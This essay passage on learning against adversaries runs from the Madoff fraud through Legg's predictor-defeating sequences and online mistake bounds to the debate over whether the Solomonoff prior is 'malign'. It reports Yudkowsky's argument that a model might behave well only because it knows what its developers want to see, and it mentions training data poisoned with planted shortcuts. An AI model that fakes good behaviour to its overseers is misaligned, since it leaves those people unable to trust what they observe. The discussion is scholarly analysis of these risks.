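Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme worth billions of dollars. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) analysed the record of Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. The record covers 215 months. According to Sherwood News, 198 of them were positive and the worst lost 0.64 per cent. An investment of $100 grew to $604, almost in a straight line. These data are close to ideal for a learner that prefers short descriptions, because a constant monthly gain plus small corrections describes nearly all of them.

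At least one better statistic would not have exposed the fraud. Although pay schemes can always be gamed, Foster and Young note that some measures of performance can't be. Bernard and Boyle applied one of these to Fairfield Sentry. It converts a series of returns into the steady return above the safe rate that a cautious investor would value equally. The fund scored about 6 per cent a year, however cautious the investor, and beat both the stock market and the strategy Madoff claimed to use. The measure protects against managers who take hidden risks with real money, but it is reliable only if the reported returns are true. A return of 6 per cent a year over nearly 18 years multiplies the money by a little under three, so by Foster and Young's reasoning even an imitator like Oz would have had about one chance in three of showing such a gain.

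The returns became suspicious once people compared them with facts that Madoff didn't control. One was how his strategy behaves. He claimed to hold a basket of large American shares, to buy options that limited his losses if the market fell, and to pay for them by selling options that gave up his gains if it rose. Bernard and Boyle simulated this over the same months using the actual market index:

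| | Average yearly return | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| The stock market index (S&P 500) | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| The claimed strategy, simulated | 11.68% | 10.72% |

The strategy could match Madoff's average return, but its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns, was more than four times as high. More realistic option prices also cut its return by about 5 percentage points a year. Someone whose firm had sold a nearly identical product had made a similar point in a complaint in the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That product lost money in months when the market fell, whereas Madoff reported only 3 losing months out of 87.

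Options volume provides an even simpler test. A court exhibit, the Madoff Trustee's *Split-Strike Conversion IA Business Options Volume Analysis* (2026), compares the trades in Madoff's books with market-wide volume. For one option on 6 January 2000, his books showed 78,706 contracts, while the market total was 421.

The auditor was another warning sign. As Hedgeweek reports, a hedge fund manager complained to the SEC that the firm's auditor was a related party to its principal. An auditor's approval normally counts as outside evidence, but if the auditor has close ties to the operator, that approval may be no better evidence than the operator's own word.

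In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009), then the SEC's Inspector General, describes how the agency missed all this. Between 1992 and 2008 it received six substantive complaints, one of which listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". It conducted two investigations and three examinations but never verified Madoff's trading through an independent third party. In 1992 it wanted records from the clearing house that holds securities, but got them from Madoff instead. Kotz says there was an "excellent chance" that asking the clearing house directly would have exposed the fraud that year. Later, staff asked another body whether Madoff held options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps. Benefits Canada reports that Madoff gave investigators his clearing-house account number in 2006 and was "astonished" that they didn't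 follow it up.

The 1992 inquiry is the closest real case to the dialogue. The SEC suspected an associate of Madoff's of running a Ponzi scheme, and made sure the associate's customers got their money back. According to Kotz, it seems not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the money from other clients. The SEC was reassured by the repayment, although Ponzi schemes repay customers with other customers' money.

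### Whether any good record survives the argument

The obvious objection is that a sceptic can use this reasoning to dismiss any success. The sceptic can say that a clever fraud would have produced the same record, whether the success belongs to a fund, a medicine or an employee.

The prior odds limit this argument. It has force against Bankman because steady returns of 20 per cent are rarer than frauds that promise them. But thousands of honest funds match the stock market. If there are 5,000 of them for every 50 frauds claiming to do the same, an investor can be 99 per cent confident that a fund making this claim is honest before looking at its record. The sceptic also has to give up the suspicion when outside checks contradict it, rather than treat each passed check as further proof of the fraudster's cunning. In the invented example, two independent checks raised the chance of skill from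 4 to 94 per cent.

The Spokesperson complains that the Ponzi hypothesis is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict when the scheme will collapse. The Epistemologist replies that "this coin always lands heads" is easier to refute than "this coin is fair", but that is no reason to believe it of every coin. The complaint is also wrong in Madoff's case. The hypothesis that he was running a Ponzi scheme implied that the clearing house would have no record of most of his trades, which anyone with access could have checked in an afternoon.

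These replies depend on the learner having a source the adversary doesn't control. Without one, the learner has only its prior odds and can't confirm or rule out its suspicion.

### The learner's own mistakes

Considering more evidence also gives the learner more chances to go wrong. The record of payments is a fact, but the learner has to guess how many managers in 100,000 are skilled. If the right number is 100 instead of 10, the chance that Bankman is skilled rises from 4 to about 30 per cent. Watching the record for longer will do little to correct the guess, because the record fits a Ponzi scheme equally well. The learner also has to guess which cases to compare with. Bankman's own past, the history of the stock market and the history of very attractive offers all suggest different odds.

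Background knowledge also misled people about Madoff. Bernard and Boyle attribute investors' confidence partly to his having chaired NASDAQ. The enforcement staff who received the most detailed complaint reacted almost at once with disbelief. Kotz found that the SEC's examinations reassured hesitant investors, and that Madoff cited them to win people over. Investors should not have treated the clean results as independent evidence of his honesty, because the examiners had largely accepted his own answers and would probably have found nothing whether he was honest or not.

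Yudkowsky accepts that there is an art to knowing when to trust a short argument on narrow data over a long one on broad data, but he offers no rule for it. He claims only that the shallowest reasoning on the narrowest data doesn't automatically deserve the most trust. That is right, but it leaves an investor with little guidance.

In the Madoff case, the best outside evidence was a simple comparison of 78,706 contracts with 421. It took one step and no theory of anybody's motives, which left little room for the reasoner's own errors. Madoff's reputation and the clean examinations also added to the evidence, but they made matters worse because he had helped to produce them. The case suggests that the value of new evidence depends on how much less likely it would be if the adversary were lying, so even a large amount of evidence can be worthless if the adversary has shaped it.

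### Whether anyone reasons like the Spokesperson

Readers of the dialogue disagreed about whether people really make the Spokesperson's argument. In a review below the text, one reader reports finding nobody who made it in earnest in 2024. Another says the pattern is common, for example when people use the phrase "hypothetical risk" to end a discussion. The Spokesperson is certainly a caricature of what people say, but a more realistic picture of what they do. The SEC closed its 1992 inquiry after the customers were repaid, without examining Madoff's own operations.

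Yudkowsky applies the lesson to AI. He argues that the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones, because a model that knew what its developers wanted to see could behave well for that reason, as a Ponzi operator repays early investors. Critics answer that the cases differ. One reviewer discusses a 2025 essay by Barnett and others that another reader had offered as an example of the Spokesperson's reasoning. But the essay does theorise. It takes the hypothesis that AI systems have alien drives, infers that their misbehaviour should look alien, and argues that most of it looks human. The reviewer thinks this inference is open to challenge, but that a lecture on unobserved causes doesn't answer it. The prior odds also differ. Investigators have seen many Ponzi schemes and can estimate how common they are, whereas nobody has past superintelligent systems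 to count. The analogy shows that good behaviour alone can't settle how more capable models will behave, but it doesn't provide the prior odds that settled the case of Bankman.

The narrow reasoner is a realistic description of machine learners in general. A network that starts from random weights and trains on a single collection of pictures has no other evidence, so it does exactly what the Spokesperson recommends. Two earlier results fit the idea of giving a learner more evidence. Unlearnable data lose their effect on networks already trained on other pictures, and in Larsen and colleagues' setting a fairly drawn sample protects a learner that picks the simplest hypothesis that fits. In both cases the preference for simplicity stays the same, but part of the evidence comes from somewhere the adversary couldn't reach.

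## The case that no preference is safe against a worst-case source

Outside checks help only if the learner has a source that the adversary can't reach. Suppose it has none, and the adversary knows exactly how the learner predicts and works out each prediction before choosing the next observation. Then no fixed preference is safe, whether for simple hypotheses or any other kind. People who accept this mostly look for a way of predicting that limits how much worse the learner can do than the best hypothesis it could have followed, instead of looking for the right preference.

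### A sequence built from the learner's own predictions

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) gives a construction that defeats any computable predictor, meaning any program that reads the record so far and always returns a prediction, 0 or 1, for the next observation. Write p(x₁…xₙ) for the prediction after n observations. The adversary sets

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{empty record}), \qquad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \qquad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2)$$

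and so on. Each observation is the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time.

Suppose that the observer across the street follows a "simplest continuation" rule (invented for this example). The rule finds the shortest block of evenings that gives the record so far when repeated, and predicts the next evening in the block. Before the first evening, "on" and "off" fit equally well, and the rule picks "on". The lamp's owner knows all this:

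| Evening | Record so far | Shortest block that fits | Prediction | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off, on | off, on | off | on |
| 4 | off, on, on | off, on, on | off | on |

On the fifth evening the shortest block is again the whole record, so the rule predicts "off" and the owner leaves the lamp on. The same thing happens every evening after that, because every block has to start with "off" and the lamp is never off again. The sequence that defeats the rule is therefore "off on the first evening and on ever after", which is about as simple as a sequence can be.

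The observer could change the rule to allow an irregular start before the repeating block, and to prefer the longer start in a tie. The new rule would predict this lamp correctly from the third evening. But the owner would counter it with a different sequence, which begins off, on, off, off.

Legg proves that the adversary's sequence is never much more complex than the predictor. To generate it, a program needs only a copy of the predictor and a short loop that runs the copy, flips its answer and adds the result to the record. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

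$$K(\text{sequence}) \le K(\text{predictor}) + c$$

where c is the length of the loop and is the same for every predictor. A learner with a simple rule can therefore always meet a simple sequence that defeats it. The hypothesis "the lamp will do the opposite of what my rule predicts" is both short and true, but the learner can't make use of it. A learner that acted on it would be following a different rule, with a different opposite.

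The adversary must compute the learner's predictions, which takes at least as much computation as the learner uses. Legg shows that this requirement limits the adversary, because one small predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence that some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth term. The predictor runs huge numbers of programs for even longer than that, so nobody could use it. Still, in principle, an adversary with much less computing power than the learner can't keep forcing mistakes.

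### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

A more elaborate predictor can cope with more sequences, and Legg's main theorem gives the price. Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Suppose that it learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It never learns its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the opposite sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, so

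$$K(\text{predictor}) > n - c$$

A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to 1,000 bits must therefore take roughly 1,000 bits to write down. Legg also shows that about 1,021 bits (plus a constant) are enough. That predictor runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits side by side and follows one that matches the data so far. Most of its length is used to store the number of those programs that produce output forever. No general procedure can compute this number, so a designer would have no way to find it.

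The theorem is about learning all sequences up to a given complexity, so a particular complex sequence may still be easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always answers "off" is eventually right about any sequence that stays "off" from some point on, however complicated the beginning.

The construction works just as well against a learner that prefers complicated hypotheses, so none of this is a reason to weaken a preference for simplicity. The construction shows that no short, fixed rule can handle every adversary of moderate complexity.

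### Doing almost as well as the best hypothesis

The usual reply comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, which makes no assumption about where the observations come from. It measures a learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in some comparison class on the same sequence. A learner that is often wrong can have low regret if every hypothesis in the class is often wrong too.

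To get such a guarantee, the learner doesn't bet on the simplest hypothesis that fits. It mixes the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by the simplicity prior. As in the two-part code, its loss each evening is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The evening probabilities multiply to give M(x), the probability of the whole record x, so the total loss is −log₂ M(x). For any hypothesis H,

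$$M(x) = \sum_{H'} 2^{-L(H')}\,P(x \mid H')$$

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-L(H)}\,P(x \mid H)$$

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)$$

The second line keeps only one term of the sum, and the third takes logarithms. The right-hand side is H's total in the two-part code. So the mixture never loses more than the lowest two-part total, even if an adversary picks the record.

If the lamp goes off on the thirteenth evening and stays off, STOP predicts everything perfectly and takes 17 bits to describe, so the mixture loses at most 17 bits in total. If only ALTERNATE and STOP have noticeable weight, the mixture gives "off" a probability of 1/129 on the thirteenth evening and loses about 7 bits.

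Solomonoff's universal prior is this mixture with all computer programs as the hypotheses. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, defines it as the probability that a general-purpose computer, fed with coin flips as its program, prints a string that starts with x. For a sequence that some 100-bit program generates, Hutter's version of the bound limits the sum of the squared errors, (1 − probability given to the actual outcome)², to about 35 over an infinite future. The predictions must therefore approach certainty. (The mixture includes programs that simulate agents with aims of their own, which raises a separate problem.)

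This prior escapes Legg's theorem because it isn't computable. A program can approximate M(x) from below but cannot compute how close its approximation is. Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that one can define an opposite sequence for the universal prior too, though no computer could produce it. A learner that people could build must mix a more limited set of hypotheses, and Legg's adversary can then beat it with a computable sequence.

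The guarantee is consistent with the construction because it limits the mixture's loss only relative to the loss of each hypothesis. On the opposite sequence, the mixture gives every actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least n bits in n rounds. By the bound, each hypothesis H then loses at least n − L(H) bits. The adversary can therefore keep defeating the mixture only by choosing a sequence on which every short hypothesis in the mixture does hardly better than a coin flip.

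### Counting mistakes

Bits of log loss are an awkward measure when the learner has to make plain yes-or-no predictions. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) uses a weighted vote of the hypotheses instead. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, here 2^(−L(H)), and the learner predicts the answer with the larger total weight. When the learner is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that was also wrong by a fixed factor, here one half.

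The total weight starts at 1 or less. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side and is then halved, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M mistakes it is at most (3/4)^M. A hypothesis that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least 2^(−L(H)−m), which can't exceed the total. Hence

$$M \le \frac{m + L(H)}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,\bigl(m + L(H)\bigr)$$

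*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses the same three-quarters argument for an infinite list of hypotheses in which later hypotheses start with lower weights.

If a 100-bit hypothesis predicts everything perfectly, the bound still allows the learner about 241 mistakes, whether there are a thousand rounds or a million. But the bound doesn't restrict when those mistakes occur, and the adversary can choose when they happen.

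The figure of 241 is partly due to the learner keeping hypotheses that have made mistakes. If one hypothesis is known to be perfect, the learner can delete each of the others at its first mistake, and then makes at most 100 mistakes. But with this method, one corrupted observation would remove the true hypothesis for good.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes for every set of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Suppose there is one hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways 100 particular rounds could go, and the hypotheses agree about all other rounds. The adversary can contradict the learner on all 100 rounds, and one hypothesis will still have been right throughout. The adversary can put these rounds wherever it likes, for instance after years of correct predictions.

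Aaronson notes that a predictor using the universal prior can make as many serious mistakes as there are bits in the true program, and can never know that it has finished making them. He then considers predicting a person. If 10¹⁴ bits were enough to describe a brain, that would be about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life. A bound that large is useless against a human adversary, unless the adversary's relevant behaviour has a much shorter description.

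### A learner that can lose everything at once

These guarantees suit a learner whose losses are small and repeated. If every wrong prediction costs £1, a learner with a perfect 100-bit hypothesis in its pool loses at most about £241, however many predictions it makes. A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't protect someone who can lose everything in one round, such as an investor in a Ponzi scheme.

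Suppose the observer starts with £1 and bets all their money on the lamp every evening at even odds, following ALTERNATE. After twelve evenings they have £4,096, and after the thirteenth they have nothing. This loss is a single mistake under the weighted majority bound, which allows about 41 when the true hypothesis is the 17-bit STOP.

Smaller stakes don't remove the problem if the adversary can vary them. Suppose the learner that an adversary can force into 100 mistakes makes 10,000 predictions. If the adversary sets the stake at £1 for the 9,900 rounds the learner gets right and £200 for the 100 it gets wrong, the learner is right 99 per cent of the time but makes a net loss of £10,100.

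### Randomised predictions

A learner can make itself harder to exploit by choosing at random. In the simplest version, it picks one hypothesis to follow each round, with probability proportional to that hypothesis's current weight. The adversary may know these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

This matters most if no hypothesis is perfect. Suppose the best 100-bit hypothesis is wrong in 30 per cent of a million rounds. The bound above then allows about 723,000 mistakes, which is worse than guessing. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that gentler penalties lower the multiplier on the hypothesis's own mistakes from 2.41 towards 2. Even a multiplier of 2 would allow 600,000 mistakes, which is still worse than guessing. No deterministic learner can guarantee a multiplier below 2. If its pool contains "always on" and "always off", an adversary who contradicts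 every prediction makes it wrong every time, while one of the two constant hypotheses is wrong at most half the time.

With randomised predictions the factor of 2 disappears. If η is the learning rate (how sharply the learner penalises mistakes) and N the number of rounds, a standard bound on the regret against H is

$$\frac{L(H)\ln 2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N}{8}$$

With the best choice of η, this comes to about 5,900 in the example. The learner's expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 305,900, hardly more than the hypothesis's 300,000.

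*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomising can halve a learner's guaranteed number of mistakes, apart from smaller terms. This holds on average, for any number of hypotheses and any limit on the best one's mistakes, and no randomised learner can guarantee better. In the case with 100 disputed rounds, the learner can toss a fair coin on each and expect 50 mistakes instead of 100. Filmus and colleagues note that halving can bring an error rate of 50 per cent, which guessing would achieve, down to a useful 25 per cent.

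Randomising doesn't defeat Legg's adversary, however. The adversary estimates the learner's probabilities and chooses whichever outcome the learner is less likely to predict, so the learner is right no more than about half the time. Randomising also makes little difference to a learner that is already confident. With odds of 128 to 1 on ALTERNATE, a randomised observer would still predict "on" for the thirteenth evening with a probability of more than 99 per cent.

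### Limits on the stake

The mistake bounds limit how much money the learner can lose only if the loss in each round is capped. If the learner risks at most £10 on each prediction, 241 mistakes cost it at most £2,410. The learner has to set this cap itself and keep to it after a long run of successes, which is when an adversary would want it raised.

A learner can also divide its stake. Suppose that the observer can bet on either outcome at even odds, and puts on "on" the share of their money that equals the mixture's probability of "on", with the rest on "off". Their money is then multiplied each evening by twice the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Over n evenings it grows by a factor of

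$$2^n M(x) \ge 2^n \times 2^{-L(H)}\,P(x \mid H)$$

so the log-loss guarantee turns directly into a guarantee about money. If the observer considers only ALTERNATE and STOP, £1 grows to £4,096 in twelve evenings, as before. On the thirteenth, 1/129 of it is on "off" and pays double, which leaves about £63. The observer who followed ALTERNATE alone has nothing.

That case makes the method look better than it would with more hypotheses, because STOP starts with a share of 1/129 when there are only two. An observer who also sets money aside for many other hypotheses might give STOP only 2⁻¹⁷ of the total, and would then be guaranteed only a sixteenth of the original £1 after thirteen evenings. For a 100-bit hypothesis the guaranteed share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is useful only if the learner can keep betting at favourable odds for a long time. Some losses also can't be divided or capped, such as when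 a driverless car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, because the car must either stop or drive on.

### Competing with every predictor on a list

No computable learner can match every hypothesis, but *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, July 2026) gives one that can match a very large class of them.

Leshem first proves a version of Legg's result for learners that predict with probabilities. For any computable learner, there is a computable sequence on which its expected number of mistakes is at least N/3 after N rounds, while some other computable predictor makes none. The figure is a third instead of a half because the adversary can only approximate the learner's probabilities. So no computable learner can compete with all computable predictors. This is partly because nobody can list them all, since no general procedure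 can tell which programs always return an answer.

Leshem's comparison class consists of the primitive-recursive predictors. Roughly, these are programs in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts, so they always finish. They include every finite-state predictor, and a program can list them all. Number them from 0. The learner brings in predictor e at round e(e + 1)/2, gives it a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), and from then on lowers its weight as its losses grow. On every sequence, the regret against predictor e after N rounds is at most

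$$\frac{e(e+1)}{2} + \sqrt{N}\,\Bigl[\ln\bigl((e+1)(e+2)\bigr) + 0.43\Bigr]$$

once the predictor has come in. For predictor 100 and a million rounds, this is about 14,700, or 1.5 per cent of the rounds. The share tends to zero as N grows. Leshem also shows that no learner can improve on the order √N, since on random coin tosses the better of "always 0" and "always 1" gets ahead of any learner by about that much.

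The first term makes the guarantee much weaker than it looks. If the list is ordered from short programs to long ones, a 20-bit program may be around number one million, and the learner would take some 550 billion rounds to include it. The theorem shows what is possible in the long run, but it would protect few real learners.

It also doesn't remove preferences, because the learner still favours predictors near the top of its list. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor ends up wrong half the time, yet a learner that mixes such predictors can beat them all, with a loss rate that falls to zero. This result depends on the order of the list. Leshem puts longer and longer tables of the sequence at every second place, so that a new table is always ready when the last one runs out. With a list in some other order, the theorem guarantees only that the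 learner does about as well as the predictors, which are wrong half the time on this sequence.

### Fewest changes of mind

One argument for preferring simplicity is itself a worst-case argument. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) treats nature as an adversary that can delay evidence for any length of time, and asks how many times it can make an inquirer change their mind before reaching the truth.

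In Kelly's example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at irregular times, and the inquirer has to find out how many. Someone who prefers simplicity always answers with the number seen so far. Nature can make them change their mind once for each new particle, but no more often.

Suppose that two particles have appeared and the inquirer jumps ahead to "three". Nature sends nothing. The inquirer must eventually go back to "two", because otherwise they would never reach the truth if the answer were two. Then nature sends the third particle. The inquirer has gone from three to two to three, which is two changes of mind, while someone who waited at "two" has made one. Nature can then force both of them to change their minds once for each further particle, so the inquirer who jumped ahead will still have made more changes.

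*Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Mayo-Wilson and Kelly, 2010) proves this for a broad class of questions. If the truth involves n successive surprises, nature can force n changes of mind on any inquirer, and n + 1 on one who starts with the true theory before any surprise has appeared. Choosing at random helps in games like rock-paper-scissors, and it halves the mistakes in a prediction game. But the paper also shows that an inquirer who settles on simple theories without randomising does no worse on changes of mind than one who randomises.

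The result compares worst cases among truths of equal complexity, so a rash guess can still turn out well. If the third particle arrives just after the inquirer says "three", they never have to retract that answer.

The main objection is that making few changes of mind doesn't make the current belief true. Kelly concedes this and claims only that preferring simplicity is the most efficient route to the truth, not that the simplest theory is true at any given point. The observer who believes ALTERNATE for twelve evenings and drops it on the thirteenth has changed their mind once, the fewest possible, and has still lost the bet. Some critics call changes of mind a merely practical matter, and Kelly replies that science penalises retractions for good reason. That reply doesn't help here, because counting changes of mind leaves out what the learner stakes on a belief while holding it.

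The argument also doesn't justify a general preference for short descriptions. Kelly rejects program length as the relevant measure of simplicity because it depends on arbitrary coding conventions, and says the argument doesn't justify preferring simplicity when inferring arbitrary computable functions. The relevant measure is how many further surprises a theory needs, given the question. The argument doesn't support a neural network's bias towards whatever it learns first either.

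Finally, Kelly's nature can delay the evidence but can't withhold it forever, whereas real adversaries can. If a network is trained on pictures with a planted shortcut that is always right, no picture contradicts the shortcut, so the network never has to revise its hypothesis and never learns what the pictures show.

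## The argument that a simplicity prior contains its own adversaries

In the attacks described so far, somebody outside the learner chose, altered or timed the data it saw. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a learner using Solomonoff's universal prior could be misled even by data that nobody had manipulated. Some short programs in that prior simulate whole universes. If intelligent beings arise in one of those universes, they might use the program's output to influence the learner's predictions. This is the claim that the universal prior is "malign". The debate has mostly taken place in blog posts and relies more on rough estimates than on proofs. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of the posts.

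### How a hypothesis could contain an adversary

Suppose that somebody feeds the output of a camera to a learner with this prior, and bases an important decision on its predictions. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which life can evolve. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading off some cell would fit into about 16 bytes, or 128 bits.
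2. The inhabitants work out their physics and find that it has a short description in some programming language. They infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in any universal prior based on that language.
3. They look for the places in their universe that a short program would be most likely to read its output from, and take control of them.
4. They work out where else people use such a prior to make important decisions, and write out the data those people have seen.
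5. When an important decision comes up, they write a false continuation that leads to the decision they want.

The learner then has a hypothesis that has fitted every observation so far and is about to be wrong. The adversary can't change the data to fit a false hypothesis, as in ordinary data poisoning, so it makes one of the learner's hypotheses fit the data. The learner gave that hypothesis its weight before seeing any data, so getting the data from a trusted source doesn't help.

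This can happen without anyone running the program. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so Christiano imagines a learner that reasons about what the prior would predict.

Xu argues that the planned deviation does not make the hypothesis longer, because the program contains no date for it. The program contains only a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide when to deviate. STOP, by contrast, is longer than ALTERNATE because it has to include the stopping date.

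### Counting the bits

The agents matter only if their hypothesis is about as short as the true one, or shorter. This is possible even though they have to reproduce data from our universe inside theirs, because the true hypothesis has to describe our physics and also specify which things in the universe the data record, when the record starts, and what code it uses. Picking out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 270 bits, unless something about that cubic metre makes it easier to describe.

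The two lengths are roughly

$$L_{\text{true}} = L(\text{our universe}) + L(\text{camera})$$

$$L_{\text{agents}} = L(\text{their universe}) + L(\text{channel}) + \log_2\frac{1}{a} + \log_2 N$$

Here L(camera) is the number of bits needed to locate the camera's data in our universe, and L(channel) is the number needed to locate the agents' output in theirs. The variable a is the chance that such agents attempt this, and N is the number of data streams they imitate, assuming they give each the same attention.

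The agents can save bits by choosing a channel that is easy to describe, such as the most energetic events in their universe, whereas a camera's location is arbitrary. They can also save bits by imitating only the streams they care about. Xu guesses that these would come from only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those where the version of the prior in use favours them, and would involve only one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would save 30 to 40 bits.

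With invented numbers, and assuming that both universes are equally simple:

| | True hypothesis | Agents' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | 300 | 300 |
| Where and how to read off the data | 300 | 100 |
| The agents attempt it (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| Which stream they imitate (1 in a trillion) | – | 40 |
| Total bits | 600 | 450 |

The agents' hypothesis is 150 bits shorter than the true one, so the learner would be almost certain of it. But if their channel took 260 bits instead of 100, the true hypothesis would be 10 bits shorter and about a thousand times as likely.

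Nobody can estimate these terms well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Xu's range for the agents' universe and channel is 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The totals also depend on the programming language, and as Leike and Hutter note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), nobody has found a principled way to choose one. Switching languages can shift the totals by up to the constant in the invariance theorem, which could easily be large enough to change the result of this comparison.

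### A rival without agents

The agents' hypothesis also has to beat every other false or roughly true hypothesis that fits the data. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Michael Cohen proposes a rival that gets the agents' main advantage without any agents. A program could search the outputs of other programs directly for data streams that people use to make important decisions, and predict that one of those streams will continue as normal. There would be no one inside the program with a reason to deviate from that prediction.

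Cohen estimated the bits for both. The ranges show where Cohen thought the best guess would probably end up after another hour's thought:

| What the program has to specify | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started before they evolve | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how the output works | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
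| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 | 47–277 |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

On the best guesses, the direct search is 66 bits shorter, so the agents would have almost no influence. Christiano objected to the first three rows. A program could search many universes for a striking pattern that only agents of this kind would make, instead of simulating one universe and relying on its inhabitants to guess the channel. Christiano expects that to be easier to specify than "important data". Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and guessed that the two searches were within 15 bits of each other. The route through the agents would then be only 5 to 35 bits longer than the direct search. The last two decisions account for 20 bits, which means that about one civilisation in a million would make both. Christiano found that surprisingly few.

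Two people who had discussed the question at length still disagreed about which hypothesis was shorter, and their estimates changed by tens of bits during one exchange. That seems a good reason not to be confident in either answer.

### Whether the agents could do it, and would want to

Cohen also doubts that the agents could control the output, because they could not learn how it works from anything in their universe. If a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. For every program that writes a 1 at some point, there is an equally likely one that writes a 0 instead, so it is unclear how the agents could make the next bit more likely to be a 1.

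Christiano's answer to the last point seems right. The agents write out all of the user's data, followed by a 1. If the channel swaps 0s and 1s, the copied data are swapped too, so the learner has already rejected that version of the hypothesis. In the versions that still fit the data, the next bit comes out as the agents intended. The wider uncertainty remains, but it also affects the true hypothesis, because only a tiny fraction of possible output rules read a particular camera. Agents who are trying to be read, and can use many channels at once, should be more likely to be read than a camera that nobody designed for the purpose.

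The agents' motive is less clear, because they would have to spend a great deal of computation on understanding other universes and would never find out whether the attempt had worked. Christiano replies that they can reduce the expected computation by making the attempt rarely. A civilisation that acts with a probability of 1 per cent lengthens its hypothesis by only 7 bits. If its hypothesis started with 1,000 times the weight of the true one, halving that weight would lower its share of the prediction only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. This works only if the agents' hypothesis starts with much more weight than the true one, which is the point in dispute. Christiano names motivation as the biggest remaining uncertainty.

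Civilisations might also push in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu thinks this unlikely, because the prior favours simplicity so strongly that one civilisation could easily outweigh all the others. If a hundred were equally strong, each could limit itself to a random 1 per cent of decisions.

### Whether a user could reason the same way

The learner may not be making a mistake. If beings elsewhere do simulate people making important decisions, those people should take seriously the possibility that they are in a simulation. Cole Wyeth used to dismiss the argument for this reason, and explains what was wrong with dismissing it on those grounds in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

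Wyeth's explanation is that the universal prior doesn't include a fact its users know, that something is using the sequence of bits to make predictions. Under the prior, the bits could just as well record conditions inside a star or a cloud of dust. The true hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that reasons. The agents' hypothesis needs few of these extra bits, because the agents imitate only data that decision-makers see. A person who already knows that they are a decision-maker has no reason to favor the agents' hypothesis for predicting this.

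This is the best explanation so far of why the prior's conclusion might be wrong rather than just strange. But Wyeth was only partly persuaded. The argument still requires a universe that is simple, evolves life fairly quickly, has plenty of computing power and contains beings who care about other universes. These beings may also have to coordinate with others like them. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

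The problem is hard to correct even when users know about it. A user could try to delete every hypothesis that contains manipulative agents, but nobody has defined such hypotheses precisely enough to identify them among programs. The user could instead act only when every hypothesis with a reasonable weight agrees. In the discussion below Xu's post, Christiano points out that this fails if the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. A user could also refuse to rely on the prior at all. Xu observes that if everybody did this, the agents would have nobody to influence and so no reason to try, though a few careless users would be enough to restore that reason.

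### Whether computable learners inherit the problem

Nobody can use the exact universal prior, and the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that this undermines the whole argument. The agents live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anybody who uses it. At most they can study people who use some practical substitute. Such a substitute has to return answers in a reasonable time, so it will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. The agents can therefore influence only the exact prior, and they can't find out what its users want to predict.

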